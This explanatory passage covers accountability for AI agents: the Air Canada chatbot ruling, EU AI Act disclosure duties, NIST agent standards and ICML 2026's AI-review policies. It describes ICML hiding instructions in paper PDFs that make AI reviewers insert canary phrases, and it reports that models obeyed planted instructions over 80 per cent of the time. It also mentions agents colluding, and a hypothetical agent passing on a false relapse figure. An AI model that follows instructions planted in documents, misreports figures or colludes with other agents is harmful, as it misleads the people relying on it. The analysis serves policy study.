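Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

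The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a passenger, not another company's agent. Suppose North's assistant told South's that 12 patients on the drug had relapsed when the true figure was 20, and South lost money by relying on it. South would probably find it harder than the passenger did to show that its reliance was reasonable, because a laboratory can ask for the table and knows how to read it. If South's assistant never asked for the table, North could argue that South had been careless too.

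Responsibility is less clear when nobody made an obvious mistake. For example, a chain of agents can turn a cautious finding into "the drug reduces relapse" even if each summary along the way is passable. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can result from many reasonable actions, leaving the victim no decisive contributor to pursue. They leave the legal answer to lawyers, but they suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding an agent at fault later.

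One official at the agency could approve the joint statement and be responsible for it, regardless of which assistant wrote each sentence. Rules that let only clinicians issue insurance denials work similarly. The official would need each laboratory's original wording, enough time to read it and the power to refuse the statement, because otherwise they could be blamed for a text they had no real chance to check or reject.

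### Disclosure duties and agent standards

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some disclosure of AI use since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect, although an amending law gave them more time to do this for systems already on the market. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

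These duties do little for principals whose agents deal with each other. If an agent telephones a shop in Paris and the shopkeeper answers, the shopkeeper should learn that the caller is AI. If the shop's own agent answers, no person is interacting with the caller, so the duty to inform people doesn't seem to apply. The agency could also publish the joint statement without mentioning AI, as long as an official had reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. Article 50 wouldn't require the agency to disclose that South had accepted a sentence in return for the right to announce the statement.

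Disclosure is also hard to enforce. Reid and colleagues note that even if a company had separate contact channels for people and agents, an undeclared agent could still use the channel for people.

The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and record-keeping, don't apply yet. The amending law has postponed them from August 2026, the start date Kaptein and colleagues give, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

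The United States is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative that aims to foster industry-led standards and protocols, so that agents from different developers can work together and people can trust them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in January and February 2026 NIST launched the initiative, asked for information on securing agents and announced listening sessions about obstacles to adopting AI. These steps don't give developers a finished standard to follow.

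### A ban on AI reviewing and 497 rejected papers

Most of the measures for agents described so far are still proposals. One exception is a public "governance graph" that set out rules for agents. In a test by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, cited by Kang and Diponegoro, it reduced collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent. The electronic-contract rules are established law in most of the United States, but their drafters had much simpler software in mind. Scientific conferences have more practical experience, because at least one has enforced a rule on AI use against hundreds of reviewers.

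*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A bans reviewers from using AI. Policy B lets them use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to list strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or write it. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, but those who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it themselves. Under both policies, reviewers remain responsible for everything in their reviews.

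The organisers chose two rules because their surveys showed a divided community. In the second survey, about 40 per cent of reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to use AI. Only 74 of the 500 people they asked replied, so each figure could be off by about 11 percentage points even if the respondents were typical. Still, the organisers had good reason to think any single rule would alienate many reviewers.

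The organisers enforced Policy A by hiding an instruction in the PDF of every paper, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The instruction told any AI system that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a human reviewer would almost never use the right pair by accident. A person then checked every review that contained its paper's phrases. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

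The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. Each paper had to have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and if that person broke the rule, the organisers rejected the paper without further review. They rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because 398 of the reviewers had broken the rule. The other 108 had no active paper that depended on their reviewing.

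The penalty also fell on co-authors who may not have known what the reviewer was doing. ICML had warned that a reviewer who failed in their duties could have all their papers rejected, so authors had a reason to nominate someone reliable. The penalty seems fair when the reviewer is the paper's only author, but it is harder to defend when a student's paper is rejected because a senior co-author pasted a paper they were reviewing into a chatbot.

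The organisers enforced the two-policy rule against 506 people, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling it "impossible to enforce". But those people were probably the least careful. The organisers admit that their method mainly catches reviewers who give the PDF to an AI system and copy out its answer. Reviewers could have learned about the hidden instruction during almost the entire review period, and they could have removed the phrases by rewording the text. The 1 per cent is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much AI use the ban prevented. The organisers also did not judge whether the flagged reviews were worse than the others.

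Policy B is even harder to enforce, because a detector of AI-written text can't show whether a reviewer used AI to polish a judgment or to make one. The organisers accept that they can't realistically enforce some parts of the policy.

The hidden instruction also exploits a weakness that developers are trying to remove. It worked because most of the models the organisers tested followed instructions planted in a document more than 80 per cent of the time. ICML forbids authors to use the same trick to get better reviews. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions would make it harder for authors to manipulate, but would also make it harder for organisers to catch people using it.

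ICLR, whose 2026 conference received the thousands of AI-generated reviews described earlier, let authors and reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for whatever the AI wrote. Requiring disclosure has the same weakness as a ban, because organisers have to detect the people who don't disclose. Holding people responsible for the content avoids this problem, because the human reviewer is at fault for an invented reference whether or not anyone can prove where it came from. The health agency could apply the same rule to the joint statement and hold each laboratory responsible for the figures and sentences it approved, without having to find out who or what wrote them.
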